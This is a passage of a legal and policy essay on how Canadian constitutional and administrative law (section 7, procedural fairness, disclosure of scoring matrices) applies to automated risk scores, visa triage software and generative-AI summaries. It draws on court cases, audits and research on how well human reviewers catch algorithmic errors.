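Heckman's argument gained support in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canadian Council for Refugees v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Under an agreement with the United States, Canada sends back most refugee claimants who arrive from there at land border crossings. One woman Canada sent back said American officials held her in solitary confinement for a week and then in an abnormally cold facility for three more weeks.

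The Court held that a risk of losing liberty or security is enough to engage section 7. It cited Heckman and described the remark in *B010* as "neither a formal statement of the law nor necessary to decide the case". Later chances to avoid removal, which the Court called safety valves, are normally relevant to whether the process is just, not to whether section 7 applies. The claimants still lost on section 7 because the Court thought these safety valves, properly used, could prevent unjust returns.

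Not all lower courts have read this as a change. The Federal Court (2025) took the older approach in *Slepcsik v. Canada*. Roman Slepcsik, a Czech Roma man, became a refugee in Canada in 1998 and a permanent resident the next year. He then visited the Czech Republic eight times, partly to attend funerals and care for relatives. In 2023 the Refugee Protection Division found that he had accepted his home country's protection again, and he automatically lost his permanent residence as a result.

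Justice Patrick Gleeson held that this finding did not engage section 7, because Slepcsik could still use other procedures before removal. He followed *Revell* (2019), a Federal Court of Appeal ruling that he considered binding. There was evidence of attempted suicide and hospitalisation among people who had lost their status. Gleeson thought some of this harm went beyond the normal consequences of removal, but he considered himself bound on that point too. He was also not satisfied that section 7 covered the loss of provincial health coverage, social services or the opportunity to work.

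Swaisland and Imrie (2026), in *A Necessary Realignment*, argue that the 2023 ruling requires lower courts to abandon this approach. Swaisland represented the Canadian Civil Liberties Association in *Slepcsik*, and the CCLA (2025) likewise wants section 7 to apply at every stage. Gleeson's best answer is that the 2023 case involved immediate removal without a risk assessment, while Slepcsik had further steps ahead of him. Yet the statute generally barred him from several of those steps, including the risk assessment, for a year. Swaisland and Imrie seem to have the better reading, though a trial judge had good reason to leave the matter to an appeal court.

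In August 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that adjudicators must consider the ban on returning people to persecution when they interpret the rules on inadmissibility, and not only at removal, according to Singh (2026), in *Federal Court of Appeal*. The ruling is based on statutory interpretation, so it does not establish that section 7 applies at that earlier stage.

### Detention, prison and the decisions left outside

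Liberty is much simpler. Even fairly minor physical restraint engages section 7, and so does moving a prisoner to stricter custody, whether or not the prison calls the move administrative. The table applies the current law to some possible uses of software.

| Use of software | Does section 7 apply to the result? |
|---|---|
| A score leads a warden to move a prisoner to stricter custody | Yes |
| A risk tool leads an officer to keep a migrant in detention | Yes |
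| A flag leads an officer to send a refugee claimant back to a foreseeable risk of detention | Yes, although exemptions may make the process just |
| A flag leads to a finding that ends someone's refugee protection | No under *Slepcsik*, but the point is under appeal |
| A sorting tool delays a student's visa | Almost certainly not |
| A fraud score stops someone's only income | Unsettled |

A student applying from abroad has an especially weak claim under section 7, because it generally protects people who are physically in Canada. The student would have to rely on the duty of fairness, which Parliament can limit. If section 7 does not cover benefits either, a province could pass a clear statute that let software suspend benefits without notice or reasons, and it would not need to invoke the notwithstanding clause.

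### Flags and sorting before an official decides

Even where section 7 covers the final decision, the government may argue that an earlier automated step did not itself deprive anyone of life, liberty or security of the person. Courts developed their rules on early stages to deal with officials' findings, so applying them to software requires some inference.

Suppose software flags 1,000 refugee claimants, and officers who see the flags find 400 of them ineligible. Other officers review the same files without the flags and find 250 ineligible. Assuming the flags never helped a claimant, they account for 150 of the 400 findings. Each person found ineligible has a 37.5% chance of having lost because of the flag, so all 400 would fail if they had to prove that it probably changed their result.

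But section 7 requires only a real connection between the state's action and the loss, and a risk of loss is enough. The flag raised the risk of an ineligibility finding from 25% to 40%. That increase should count as an interference if being found ineligible exposes the person to detention or persecution, even though the officer's decision is also a cause.

Sorting files into queues is usually a weaker case for section 7 protection. If officers reach the same results in every queue, the software has caused only delay, and the 30-month delay in Blencoe was not enough to engage section 7. Delay matters much more to someone in detention, who spends each extra day in custody.

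Heckman's approach to immigration cases addresses the worry that people would sue over every flag by letting a court decline to hear a challenge if a later proceeding will deal with it adequately. The later decision-maker must be independent, give the person a fair hearing and have the power to provide a remedy. On that test, an officer who sees a flag but cannot question it would not be an adequate substitute for a court.

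The safety valves in the 2023 ruling are a harder problem for claimants. The government could accept that a flag engages section 7 but argue that the officer's later review cures any mistake. The Supreme Court asked whether the exemptions would work if officials interpreted and applied them properly. A court that took the same approach to software might assume that officers correct bad flags, and not ask how often they do.

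### Rulings that would settle the question

In *Slepcsik*, Gleeson certified a question about whether the provisions are constitutional, which allowed an appeal. The case was before the Federal Court of Appeal in May 2026, when the Asper Centre's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Intervener* (2026) argued that the automatic loss of permanent residence is cruel and unusual treatment under section 12 of the Charter. A ruling that the original finding engages section 7 would greatly help people who want to challenge early automated steps. But the court could also uphold the provisions as consistent with fundamental justice without deciding whether section 7 is engaged, as the Supreme Court did in *Chiarelli*.

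For benefits, the Supreme Court would have to decide whether stopping an existing subsistence payment deprives someone of security of the person. The best test case would include the evidence of hardship that Gosselin lacked. It might involve a recipient who still met every condition for the benefit, had no other income, and missed rent or medication because a score stopped the payments.

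## What a person can learn about the system that judged them

A prisoner moved to stricter custody does not have to argue about whether section 7 applies, but he still has to show that something went wrong. If a computer produced his security rating, he may not know how it was calculated. The leading Canadian case on this problem is *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), in which the scoring was probably simple enough to check by hand.

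### The missing scoring matrix

In 2001, five men serving sentences for murder or manslaughter went to court in British Columbia because the federal prison service had moved them from minimum to medium security. Headquarters had told staff to review prisoners at Ferndale Institution who were serving life sentences and had not completed a program for violent offenders. Officials told four of the men that a computerised scale had rated them medium security. They told the fifth, Terry May, that the scale could not rate him as minimum because he had not completed the program.

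The prisoners in *May v. Warden of Ferndale Institution* (2001) asked for the scoring matrix, which would show how the security classification scale turned facts about them into points and a security level. Officials replied that no matrix was available. Justice R.J. Bauman of the Supreme Court of British Columbia accepted that answer and held that the prison service could not have withheld something that was not available. He also reviewed each prisoner's file and concluded that officers had considered the prisoner's individual circumstances.

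The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in December 2005, six to three. The majority admitted new evidence and, according to a summary by the law firm Harper Grey, found that the matrix had been available at the relevant time. It declared the transfers void. The court's case file, *Terry Lee May, et al. v. Warden of Ferndale Institution, et al*, shows that by then only Gareth Robinson was still in medium security under the decision he had challenged. The court ordered his return to minimum security, more than four years after Bauman dismissed his case.

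The matrix mattered even though officers had read the files. A prisoner who knows only that he scored "medium" cannot tell whether he lost points for an old escape, for a fight that another prisoner started, or for the program he had not taken. With the matrix, he can recalculate his score. May might also have learned that the software treated the missing program as an absolute bar, and argued that the prison service had not really considered his own case, which its statute required it to do.

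### The statute, the duty of fairness and section 7

The *Corrections and Conditional Release Act* requires federal prison officials to give a prisoner all the information they will consider in a transfer decision, or a summary of it, a reasonable time beforehand. Provincial prisoners and benefit recipients cannot rely on that Act. But Harper Grey reports that the majority in *May* also found a clear breach of procedural fairness, a duty that does not depend on the Act, so people outside federal prisons can use that part of the ruling. A government lawyer would reply that the court found the breach where Parliament had already required generous disclosure.

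*May* does not establish a constitutional right to a scoring matrix, because the majority did not decide the case under section 7. In 2004 the Chief Justice had dismissed May's motion to state a constitutional question, a formal step for challenging the validity of a law, and the majority could give the men what they wanted without such a question.

If Parliament repealed the disclosure duty and said clearly that prisoners could not see how the scale worked, a prisoner would have to rely on section 7. His best argument would combine *May* with *Suresh*, the 2002 case about deportation to torture. *May* treats the matrix as part of the case against him, and *Suresh* holds that the Constitution requires him to know that case when enough is at stake. A court would probably accept this argument for a move to stricter custody, but would be less likely to accept it for a decision about a benefit,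 because section 7 may not apply to such decisions.

### Who has to prove what

The Supreme Court of Canada improved prisoners' position further in *Mission Institution v. Khela* (2014). Gurkirpal Khela was serving a life sentence for murder and had moved from maximum to medium security. After someone stabbed another prisoner, the prison received information that Khela had hired two men to do it in exchange for three grams of heroin. The warden sent him back to maximum security, relying partly on information that she neither showed him nor adequately summarised.

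The Act lets officials withhold only as much information as is strictly necessary to protect someone's safety, the prison's security or a lawful investigation. The warden had not invoked this exception, so the court held the transfer unlawful without deciding whether it was otherwise reasonable.

Khela had used habeas corpus, a procedure for testing whether a detention is lawful. Once a prisoner raises a legitimate doubt, officials have to justify the detention and prove they disclosed what the statute requires. On ordinary judicial review, the person challenging the decision has to show what is wrong with it. For anyone challenging a score, this difference may matter more than the wording of any disclosure rule, because officials have the records and the person does not.

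The court added that officials must explain why they consider their evidence reliable, and that a transfer based on unreliable evidence is unlawful. A prisoner could presumably demand the same explanation for a risk score, although the court was not discussing software. The prison service in *Ewert* would have struggled to provide one, because it had not researched whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

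In *Dorsey v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled six to three that prisoners can also use habeas corpus to challenge a refusal to move them to lower security. This should help prisoners whose scores overstate how dangerous they are. Such a score often keeps a prisoner at his current security level, and before *Dorsey* a court might have ruled that he had not lost any liberty.

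### An informant who took it back

Justice John Keith of the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia applied both rulings in *Conteh v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). Ishmail Conteh, who began a life sentence at 16, had spent less than a year in medium security when officials moved him back to maximum in January 2026. His parole officer had scored him at 24.5 on the Security Reclassification Scale, the tool from *May*, which put him in the maximum-security range. Conteh received the score with his other papers, and Keith did not have to examine how the points added up.

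The case depended on a confidential informant's allegations. The prison service had given Conteh a summary of its intelligence and the judge the underlying material under seal, as the Act allows. The informant withdrew the allegations after the warden's final decision but weeks before the March hearing. The prison service told the court about the withdrawal only partway through the hearing, after its intelligence officer had testified and the judge had asked about the same allegations for a different reason.

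The government argued that the withdrawal came too late to affect the warden's decision, that the prison service considered the withdrawal unreliable, and that other intelligence justified the transfer. Keith agreed that the warden could not be faulted for ignoring a withdrawal that had not happened yet. But he held that the service owed the court a full account of why it trusted its source, especially because Conteh could not see the material and only the judge could test it. He described the court's attitude to such assessments as "deference, not blind faith". He also refused to set the informant's evidence aside and uphold the transfer on the rest, because the service had relied on the cumulative effect of its intelligence. Conteh went back to medium security.

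Suppose a prison service transfers a man in January based on a software score, then discovers in February that an update had made the software count dismissed charges as convictions. If he challenges the transfer in March, the ruling in *Conteh* supports telling him and the judge about the fault before the hearing, even if the service believes the fault made no difference in his case. The ruling would also support disclosing a validation study with poor results.

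However, this is one trial judge's decision, and it depends heavily on what Conteh stood to lose. The government had cited cases in which courts expected little disclosure of later information. Keith distinguished them because they concerned matters like a copyright tariff and a plan to burn old tires in a cement plant, and none involved anyone's liberty. Under the sliding scale, people with less at stake are owed less procedural protection, so a visa applicant could not count on the same treatment.

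Officials can also say that a score did not determine the result. According to remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, a website that tracks Canada's Parliament, a parole officer also assesses the prisoner's adjustment to the institution, the risk of escape and public safety, so the final security level sometimes differs from the score. This wider assessment is good practice, but it gives the service an answer to almost any criticism of the scale. By Keith's reasoning, though, if the service presented the score as part of its case for the transfer, it should not be able to call the score unimportant once somebody finds a mistake in it.

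### Chinook and the immigration cases

People refused visas have had much less success. Many of their cases concern Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that the immigration department built to help officers process temporary residence applications. It shows information from the department's main case system in a simpler display, lets officers work through many applications at once, and helps them write notes for refusals. The department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no decisions.

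In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant argued that the use of Chinook made the refusal unfair. The Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. It would therefore judge the decision on the record and the officer's reasons, whether or not artificial intelligence was used. If the department's description of Chinook is right, the court was wrong to think the software used artificial intelligence, but the error did not matter under the court's approach.

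Arguments about Chinook also failed in *Raja*, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, all decided in 2023. The court found that using the tool was not unfair in itself and that the applicants had not shown it affected their own cases. Critics say this is circular, because applicants have to show how the tool affected the decision before they can obtain the records that would show it.

Someone refused a visa abroad normally has 60 days to ask the Federal Court for permission to bring a case. To get it, she has to show an arguable case, usually with only the refusal letter and the officer's notes. The department has to produce its full record only if the court gives permission, and that record contains only what the department still has. Officers copy their notes from the Chinook spreadsheet into the main case system, and the department does not keep the spreadsheet. The applicant may therefore never learn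 whether Chinook flagged a word in her file, whether the officer picked the reasons from a set of standard phrases, or how many other applications were on the screen.

In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the Federal Court said that the reasons and the evidence were enough to decide the case, but it warned about deleting records.

The court's reply is right in many cases. If an officer refused a student for having too little money and her bank statements show plenty, she can win without knowing anything about Chinook. If the statements show an empty account, it is hard to see why the officer's use of Chinook should get the refusal overturned.

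The reply works less well when an officer could reasonably have decided either way. A visa officer often has to guess whether someone will leave Canada at the end of a visit, and a careful officer could approve or refuse many of these files. Suppose a tool flags some applicants and officers then refuse most of the borderline ones, though they would have approved them without the flag. Each refusal would come with acceptable reasons, so a judge reading one file would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to compare the flags across many files to see the pattern.

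Deleting the records also removes the evidence that could prove the court's reply wrong in a particular case. An applicant could cite the second *Charkaoui* appeal, which required the intelligence service to keep its interview notes rather than just summaries, and argue that the notes an officer copies out of Chinook are also a kind of summary. The analogy is imperfect because Charkaoui faced detention and removal, but keeping a spreadsheet takes very little effort.

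An appeal court may not settle this soon. A person who loses an immigration case in the Federal Court can generally appeal only if the judge certifies a serious question of general importance that would decide the appeal. A judge who finds that Chinook made no difference has reason not to certify a question about it, because the answer would not decide the appeal.

The prison cases suggest a way out of the circle. Before officials have to justify a detention, a prisoner must show "some basis in fact and law" for thinking it unlawful, a phrase Keith quoted from *Dorsey*. He does not have to prove his whole case from documents he has never seen. The Federal Court could treat software similarly. An applicant would have to show that the department used a tool on her file and that the tool could plausibly have influenced the result. The department would then have to produce what the tool showed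 the officer, or explain why it no longer could. This would be modest disclosure for a visa, and the case would end if the records proved harmless.

### What to disclose for each kind of system

A prisoner scored on a points scale can learn almost everything he needs from the scoring matrix. Other systems have no single equivalent document, so the person needs several records that each provide part of that information.

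| Record | Where it helps most | What the person could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs about this person | Every system | Wrong or misread facts, such as another man's escape attempt |
| Points or weights | Points scales and simple statistical models | A factor that counts too heavily or that the law makes irrelevant |
| Threshold for action | Points scales and machine-learned scores | The choice of cut-off, or an officer's treatment of a near miss as a clear case |
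| Test results, including for similar people | Machine-learned scores and language models | Whether the output is reliable enough to use for this decision |
| Prompt (the instructions to the model) | Language models | Slanted instructions or a mistake about the law |
| Logs of the documents supplied, the output and the officer's edits | Language models | A missing document, or a claim that the officer considered the whole file |

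An agency should disclose the inputs first, because the person affected is usually the best judge of whether they are accurate. The woman with the fraud score can recognise her brother's deposits without knowing any statistics. The agency should give her the data in the form the software used, since converting it may have introduced the mistake. Her bank statement might correctly record a transfer from her brother that the model received as "irregular income".

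Knowing the weights helps her less as models become more complicated. In a simple model, each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and she could see that irregular deposits had added 30 points to her score. A machine-learned model may combine hundreds of inputs, and a deposit might raise the score only when the account is new and the rent is overdue. A printout of every calculation would overwhelm her. It would be more useful to tell her how the result would change if the model left out her brother's deposits, much as the EU's highest court suggested for the refused phone customer.

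Test results may be even more valuable, because a high score can mean much less than it appears to. Suppose 1% of an agency's 100,000 recipients are hiding income, and the model flags 80% of those 1,000 people and 4% of the 99,000 honest ones. It would flag 4,760 people, of whom only 800, or about 17%, are hiding income.

| | Recipients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding income | 1,000 | 800 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 3,960 |
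| Total | 100,000 | 4,760 |

Only 800 of the 4,760 people flagged, about one in six, are hiding anything. An officer who sees "91 out of 100" may well think the woman is almost certainly cheating. If the agency had to disclose these figures, she could argue, without understanding how the model works, that a flag justifies asking her a question but not stopping her payments.

She would also want to know how accurate the model is for people like her, a point Jeffrey Ewert pressed for 18 years. A model that is accurate overall may be less accurate for people whose relatives help them with money. If the agency has never checked, it should have to tell her.

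An agency that uses a language model to summarize a refugee claimant's file has to save the original summary when the model produces it, along with the model's version and the documents it was given. Running the model again later may produce a different summary. Asking it why it left out a doctor's report would not help much, because it may give a plausible reason that isn't the actual one. The model's weights would not help either, since they are billions of numbers that mean nothing to the claimant, or to most engineers looking at one case.

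With those logs, the claimant's lawyer could find out whether the model received the doctor's report. If it didn't, because a clerk forgot to scan the report or the software cut off the end of a long file, other claimants may have the same problem. If the model received the report but did not use it, the lawyer could ask how often that happens. In either case, the claimant could compare the summary with the file, which requires knowledge of the case but no technical skill.

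The prompt could be just as important. An instruction to "summarise the claim and list any inconsistencies" will tend to produce a summary that emphasises reasons for doubt. A refugee board member might read the summary as neutral. The claimant could fairly compare it to the staff memorandum in *Suresh* and ask for a chance to answer it.

Agencies will object that disclosure helps people cheat. If everyone knows a fraud model ignores deposits under $200, some people will arrange to receive $190. This concern is reasonable for thresholds and search terms, but less so for a person's own data or a model's error rate, which are hard to exploit. Federal prison law has a sensible test for such cases. Officials can withhold what is strictly necessary to protect a listed interest, but they have to invoke the exception and prove they had reasonable grounds for it. An immigration or benefits agency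 could work under the same rule, and it should have to justify each item it withholds instead of classifying the whole system as secret.

### Trade secrets in three American cases

In *May*, the prison service failed to produce the matrix, but not to protect a company's business. When an agency buys its software, though, the vendor may refuse to let anyone see how it works. American courts have dealt with this problem several times, with inconsistent results.

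Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges after a drive-by shooting he denied taking part in. At sentencing, the judge referred to his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose developer treated its method as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that the developer does not reveal how it weighs the factors.

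The result in *Loomis* is hard to reconcile with *May*. Loomis could check his inputs but not the points assigned to them, and the officials in *May* also had grounds other than the score for their decisions. A warning may make a judge more cautious, but it would not have helped Loomis find a mistake in the weights. A Canadian court should follow *May*, particularly since Loomis was facing prison and so had more at stake than the men in *May*, who were contesting which prison they would live in.

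Teachers in Houston had more success in court, though they had less at stake. Their school district used a private company's algorithm to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and student performance at first made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The company kept the algorithm secret, and the district did not check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed because a teacher who might lose a job over a score had no meaningful way to find out whether it was right. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the software than any teacher would get. The district also would not correct a single teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's.

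The judge reasoned that the company could keep its algorithm secret, but that an agency that cannot treat people fairly under that secrecy should stop using the algorithm for those decisions. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. This is a good approach because it puts the burden of secrecy on the agency, which chose the software and could have negotiated a better contract, and it gives vendors a reason to offer one.

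Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Sixteen of them sued on behalf of about 3,600 participants in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, arguing that the formula was unsound, the notices were inadequate and the state reduced their help without first giving them a fair hearing. When their side was able to examine the formula, they learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as unreliable before building it. In 2016 the judge held that the formula violated due process.

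No participant could have learned about those discarded records from a letter about one budget, and few could have afforded the experts on their own. The case was also easier because nobody had to show that the formula had got a particular person's budget wrong. Canadian applicants who sue individually over Chinook have neither advantage.

### An expert who can see the model

In security cases, special advocates examine secret evidence on a person's behalf. A court could similarly allow scrutiny of a vendor's risk model without making its method public, by appointing an independent expert to inspect the model in confidence, test it on the affected person's data and report what a lawyer needs to know.

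This should work better for software than for intelligence. A special advocate can hardly speak to the person after seeing the file. But a model's secrets are mostly about its design, so the woman with the fraud score could explain her brother's loan to the expert at length without learning anything a competitor would want. Courts already protect commercial information with confidentiality orders, which can let lawyers and experts on both sides see material the public cannot. So the person's own expert should normally get access, with a court-appointed expert as a fallback for people who cannot afford to hire one.

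The expert would still need something to inspect. The federal Directive requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary software. A province that signed a contract without such a term might have to tell the judge that it cannot find out how its own system works. The judge should then treat the score as evidence whose reliability the province has not shown, as *Khela* would allow in a prisoner's case, and ask whether the decision can stand without it.

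Cost is the main obstacle, but one examination could serve everyone the model scored. A court or tribunal could commission it once, keep the confidential parts sealed, and give each later claimant the findings on accuracy along with her own inputs. The agency should have to pay for a new examination whenever it significantly changes the model.

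## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

If an independent expert tells a court how often a model is wrong, the government can answer that its officials catch the mistakes before they harm anyone. The federal Directive's requirement that a human make the final decision at Level III and above rests on the same assumption. Researchers have tested that assumption for several years, mostly using risk scores for American defendants. The results depend heavily on who the reviewers are and what they can see besides the score.

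### Online workers with a risk score

Ben Green, who surveyed human-oversight policies, also ran experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen on whether people catch an algorithm's errors. In 2019 they asked more than 500 online workers to read short profiles of American defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The experiment compared workers who saw an algorithm's risk score with workers who did not, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

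The score improved the workers' predictions, but the workers still did worse than the score alone. They could not tell when the score was wrong. They also responded to it unevenly, raising their estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones.

Green and Chen published a larger experiment in 2021, in which 2,140 people made decisions as well as predictions. When they saw a risk score, they gave more weight to risk in deciding whom to detain, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9%. In a second task, about government loans, the score made them more cautious and they gave out 8.3% less aid. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites this work as evidence that a score can change how people weigh evidence even while they are formally responsible. This is a problem for any decision that should depend on more than risk, such as the decision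 on a humanitarian application like Mavis Baker's.

The order in which people see information may also matter. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), online workers first made their own prediction about each of 50 defendants. In one version, software then showed them the risk score only if it estimated that the score would be more accurate than their prediction. This selective advice improved their predictions more than showing the score every time.

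The workers' pay suggests how hard the task was. Each prediction scored one minus the square of its distance from the outcome, so a worker who put the risk at 30% for a defendant who then failed scored 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51. Fifty perfect predictions would have earned a bonus of $3, and answering "50%" every time would have earned $2.25. The average bonus was $2.31. People who can barely beat a constant guess are unlikely to correct an algorithm, but a benefits officer who can telephone the applicant can get much more information.

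### A trial with a real judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool in an American court. The judge made every final decision but received the tool's recommendations only in randomly selected cases. The researchers asked how often the judge imposed cash bail on defendants who would otherwise have failed on pretrial release, and how often the judge did not impose it on those who would have succeeded.

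The recommendations did not make the judge more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse. Green and Chen found nearly the reverse, with the algorithm performing better than the people.

Part of the explanation is probably that a judge knows more than an online worker reading a short profile. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that judges can notice things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Judges can also respond to things that predict very little, such as a defendant's demeanour, or decide differently when tired. The scores are also far from perfect. In studies of six pretrial tools, a defendant who failed got a higher score than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

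Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. So officials do not always defer to a machine, and an agency could instead have staff who ignore a good tool.

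### Good and bad overrides

A high override rate shows that reviewers are willing to disagree with the software, but not that they disagree in the right cases. If software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong, two officers could each override 100 of them, with one correcting every error and the other correcting none.

| | Officer who spots mistakes | Officer who overrides at random |
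|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Mistakes left after review | 40 | 180 |

Both officers override the software in 10% of cases, but the first removes more than half of the software's mistakes, while the second nearly doubles them.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. A rule that only requires a human reviewer doesn't ensure that the reviewer will improve on the algorithm's decisions.

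Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a screening tool show staff some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could assess the case without the score.

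Overrides can also make a disparity worse. The Auditor General of Canada's 2022 audit found that prison staff overrode minimum-security ratings to impose stricter custody more often when the prisoner was Indigenous. The staff may have had good reasons that the rating scale left out. But a prisoner could get an accurate score and still lose residual liberty because of the human review, so the prison service should have to test its overrides as well as its scales.

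### Reviewing a language model's summary

An official who sees a risk score can compare it with the file, but a language model's summary replaces part of the file, and the official may have nothing else to read. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Reviewing such a system is difficult because trusting it is usually right, and it is easy to read the evidence as confirming an answer one has already seen.

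A Canadian study, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), suggests what a summary might miss. Researchers working with a large child welfare agency had language models read caseworkers' notes and track families' progress. The models could follow the themes of a case over time, but they could not correctly pick out the notes that contained information about the family's goals, particularly in complex cases. Newer models may well do better, but an agency would still need to test them on its own hardest files, because those are the files where caseworkers most want help and have the most difficulty checking it.

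The closest evidence on refugee claims comes from Britain, where the interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that specialists at the ministry checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, and that the error rate in those checks was higher than in the earlier pilot.

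Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or about 22%. If the ministry chose them at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. A failed summary does not always lead to a wrong decision, since the official can go back to the transcript. But the claimant, who is best able to notice a mistake and is allowed to correct the transcript, never sees the summary. The ministry therefore relies on an official who was not at the interview, or may have forgotten the details, to catch errors.

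### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) tries to protect its visa officers from automation bias by not showing them the software's analysis. It began using the software to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the system to all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government records, explains that officers wrote some of the rules and that software derived others by searching past applications for combinations of facts that reliably went with approval or refusal.

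The system identifies routine applications, including some from people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. It can approve eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the conditions for the visa. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) put the time saved in assessing eligibility at 87% for simple files.

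*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's impact assessment of this system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. According to the assessment, officers make every refusal, and they can reconsider an eligibility approval if something in the file raises doubts. They do not learn the rules that sorted the file or receive the system's analysis.

Hiding the analysis is a sensible precaution, and Green and Chen's results support it. But officers can still infer something from which files reach them. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants do not qualify, and the software approves 40 of the 70 who do. Among the 60 files left for officers, half the applicants do not qualify, up from 30%. An officer could reasonably become more suspicious of every remaining file, including the 30 from people who should get a visa. The department trains officers that the lack of automatic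 approval does not mean they should refuse a file. In another impact assessment, from 2023, IRCC lists automation bias as a risk and says the user manual tells officers that the sorting categories give no guidance on risk.

It is harder to tell whether the training works. The department sends some of the applications that the software would have approved to an officer for full review, which is a good way to find people the software should not have approved. But this check can't find people whom an officer wrongly refused after the software did not select their applications for approval. To find them, the department would have to give a sample of refused files to new officers who did not know how the software had sorted the files or what the first officer had decided.

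The peer review does not show whether officers catch the system's errors either. Canada's National Research Council did the review in 2018, a year before the Directive, and IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that the review does not cover everything in the Directive. Das and colleagues found that it mainly evaluated the model, not how officers make decisions. The peer reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that people can follow, because it was easier to explain. This was probably the right choice, but it does little to help applicants who never see the tree.

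Officers may also have very little time. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*) that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. That might be enough for an applicant who has visited Canada five times and gone home on schedule, but it is not enough to read a bank history, an employer's letter and an explanation of why a previous visit ran late.

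Moayyed also argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once a system has marked it as high-risk. The department uses a separate tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, to find patterns in confirmed fraud and select applications for extra verification. The department says it does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide those applications. If so, an officer might see only that someone has asked for more checks, but that alone could make the officer suspicious.

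The department's assurance that people make the decisions applies to refusals more than approvals. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programs in which software can give final approval without an officer, electronic travel authorisations, which many visitors need to fly to Canada without a visa, and a temporary emergency program for Ukrainians. Automating only approvals is reasonable because a mistaken approval usually does not hurt the applicant, but it works less well if officers then have too little time for the remaining applicants.

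### A scientist refused over somebody else's job

In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was doing research at McMaster University in Ontario. According to the refusal letter, her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming (Powell 2026, *When AI gets it wrong*, recounting the Toronto Star's original reporting). Adé had never done any of this work or claimed to.

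In the letter, the department also disclosed that it had used generative AI in processing the application. According to the Star's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, this was believed to be the first time the department had disclosed this in an immigration refusal. The department stated in a disclaimer that an officer had verified all the generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have made that decision, and the department maintained that a human officer had.

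Both statements could be true. An officer may have read the description, noticed that it did not match the experience Adé claimed, and refused the application for that reason. A human would then have made the decision, and it would have been logical if the description had been correct. But verifying the description meant comparing it with what Adé had submitted. Anyone who did that with reasonable care should have seen that assembling robot panels is not an immunologist's work, so the officer either did not make the comparison or made it very badly.

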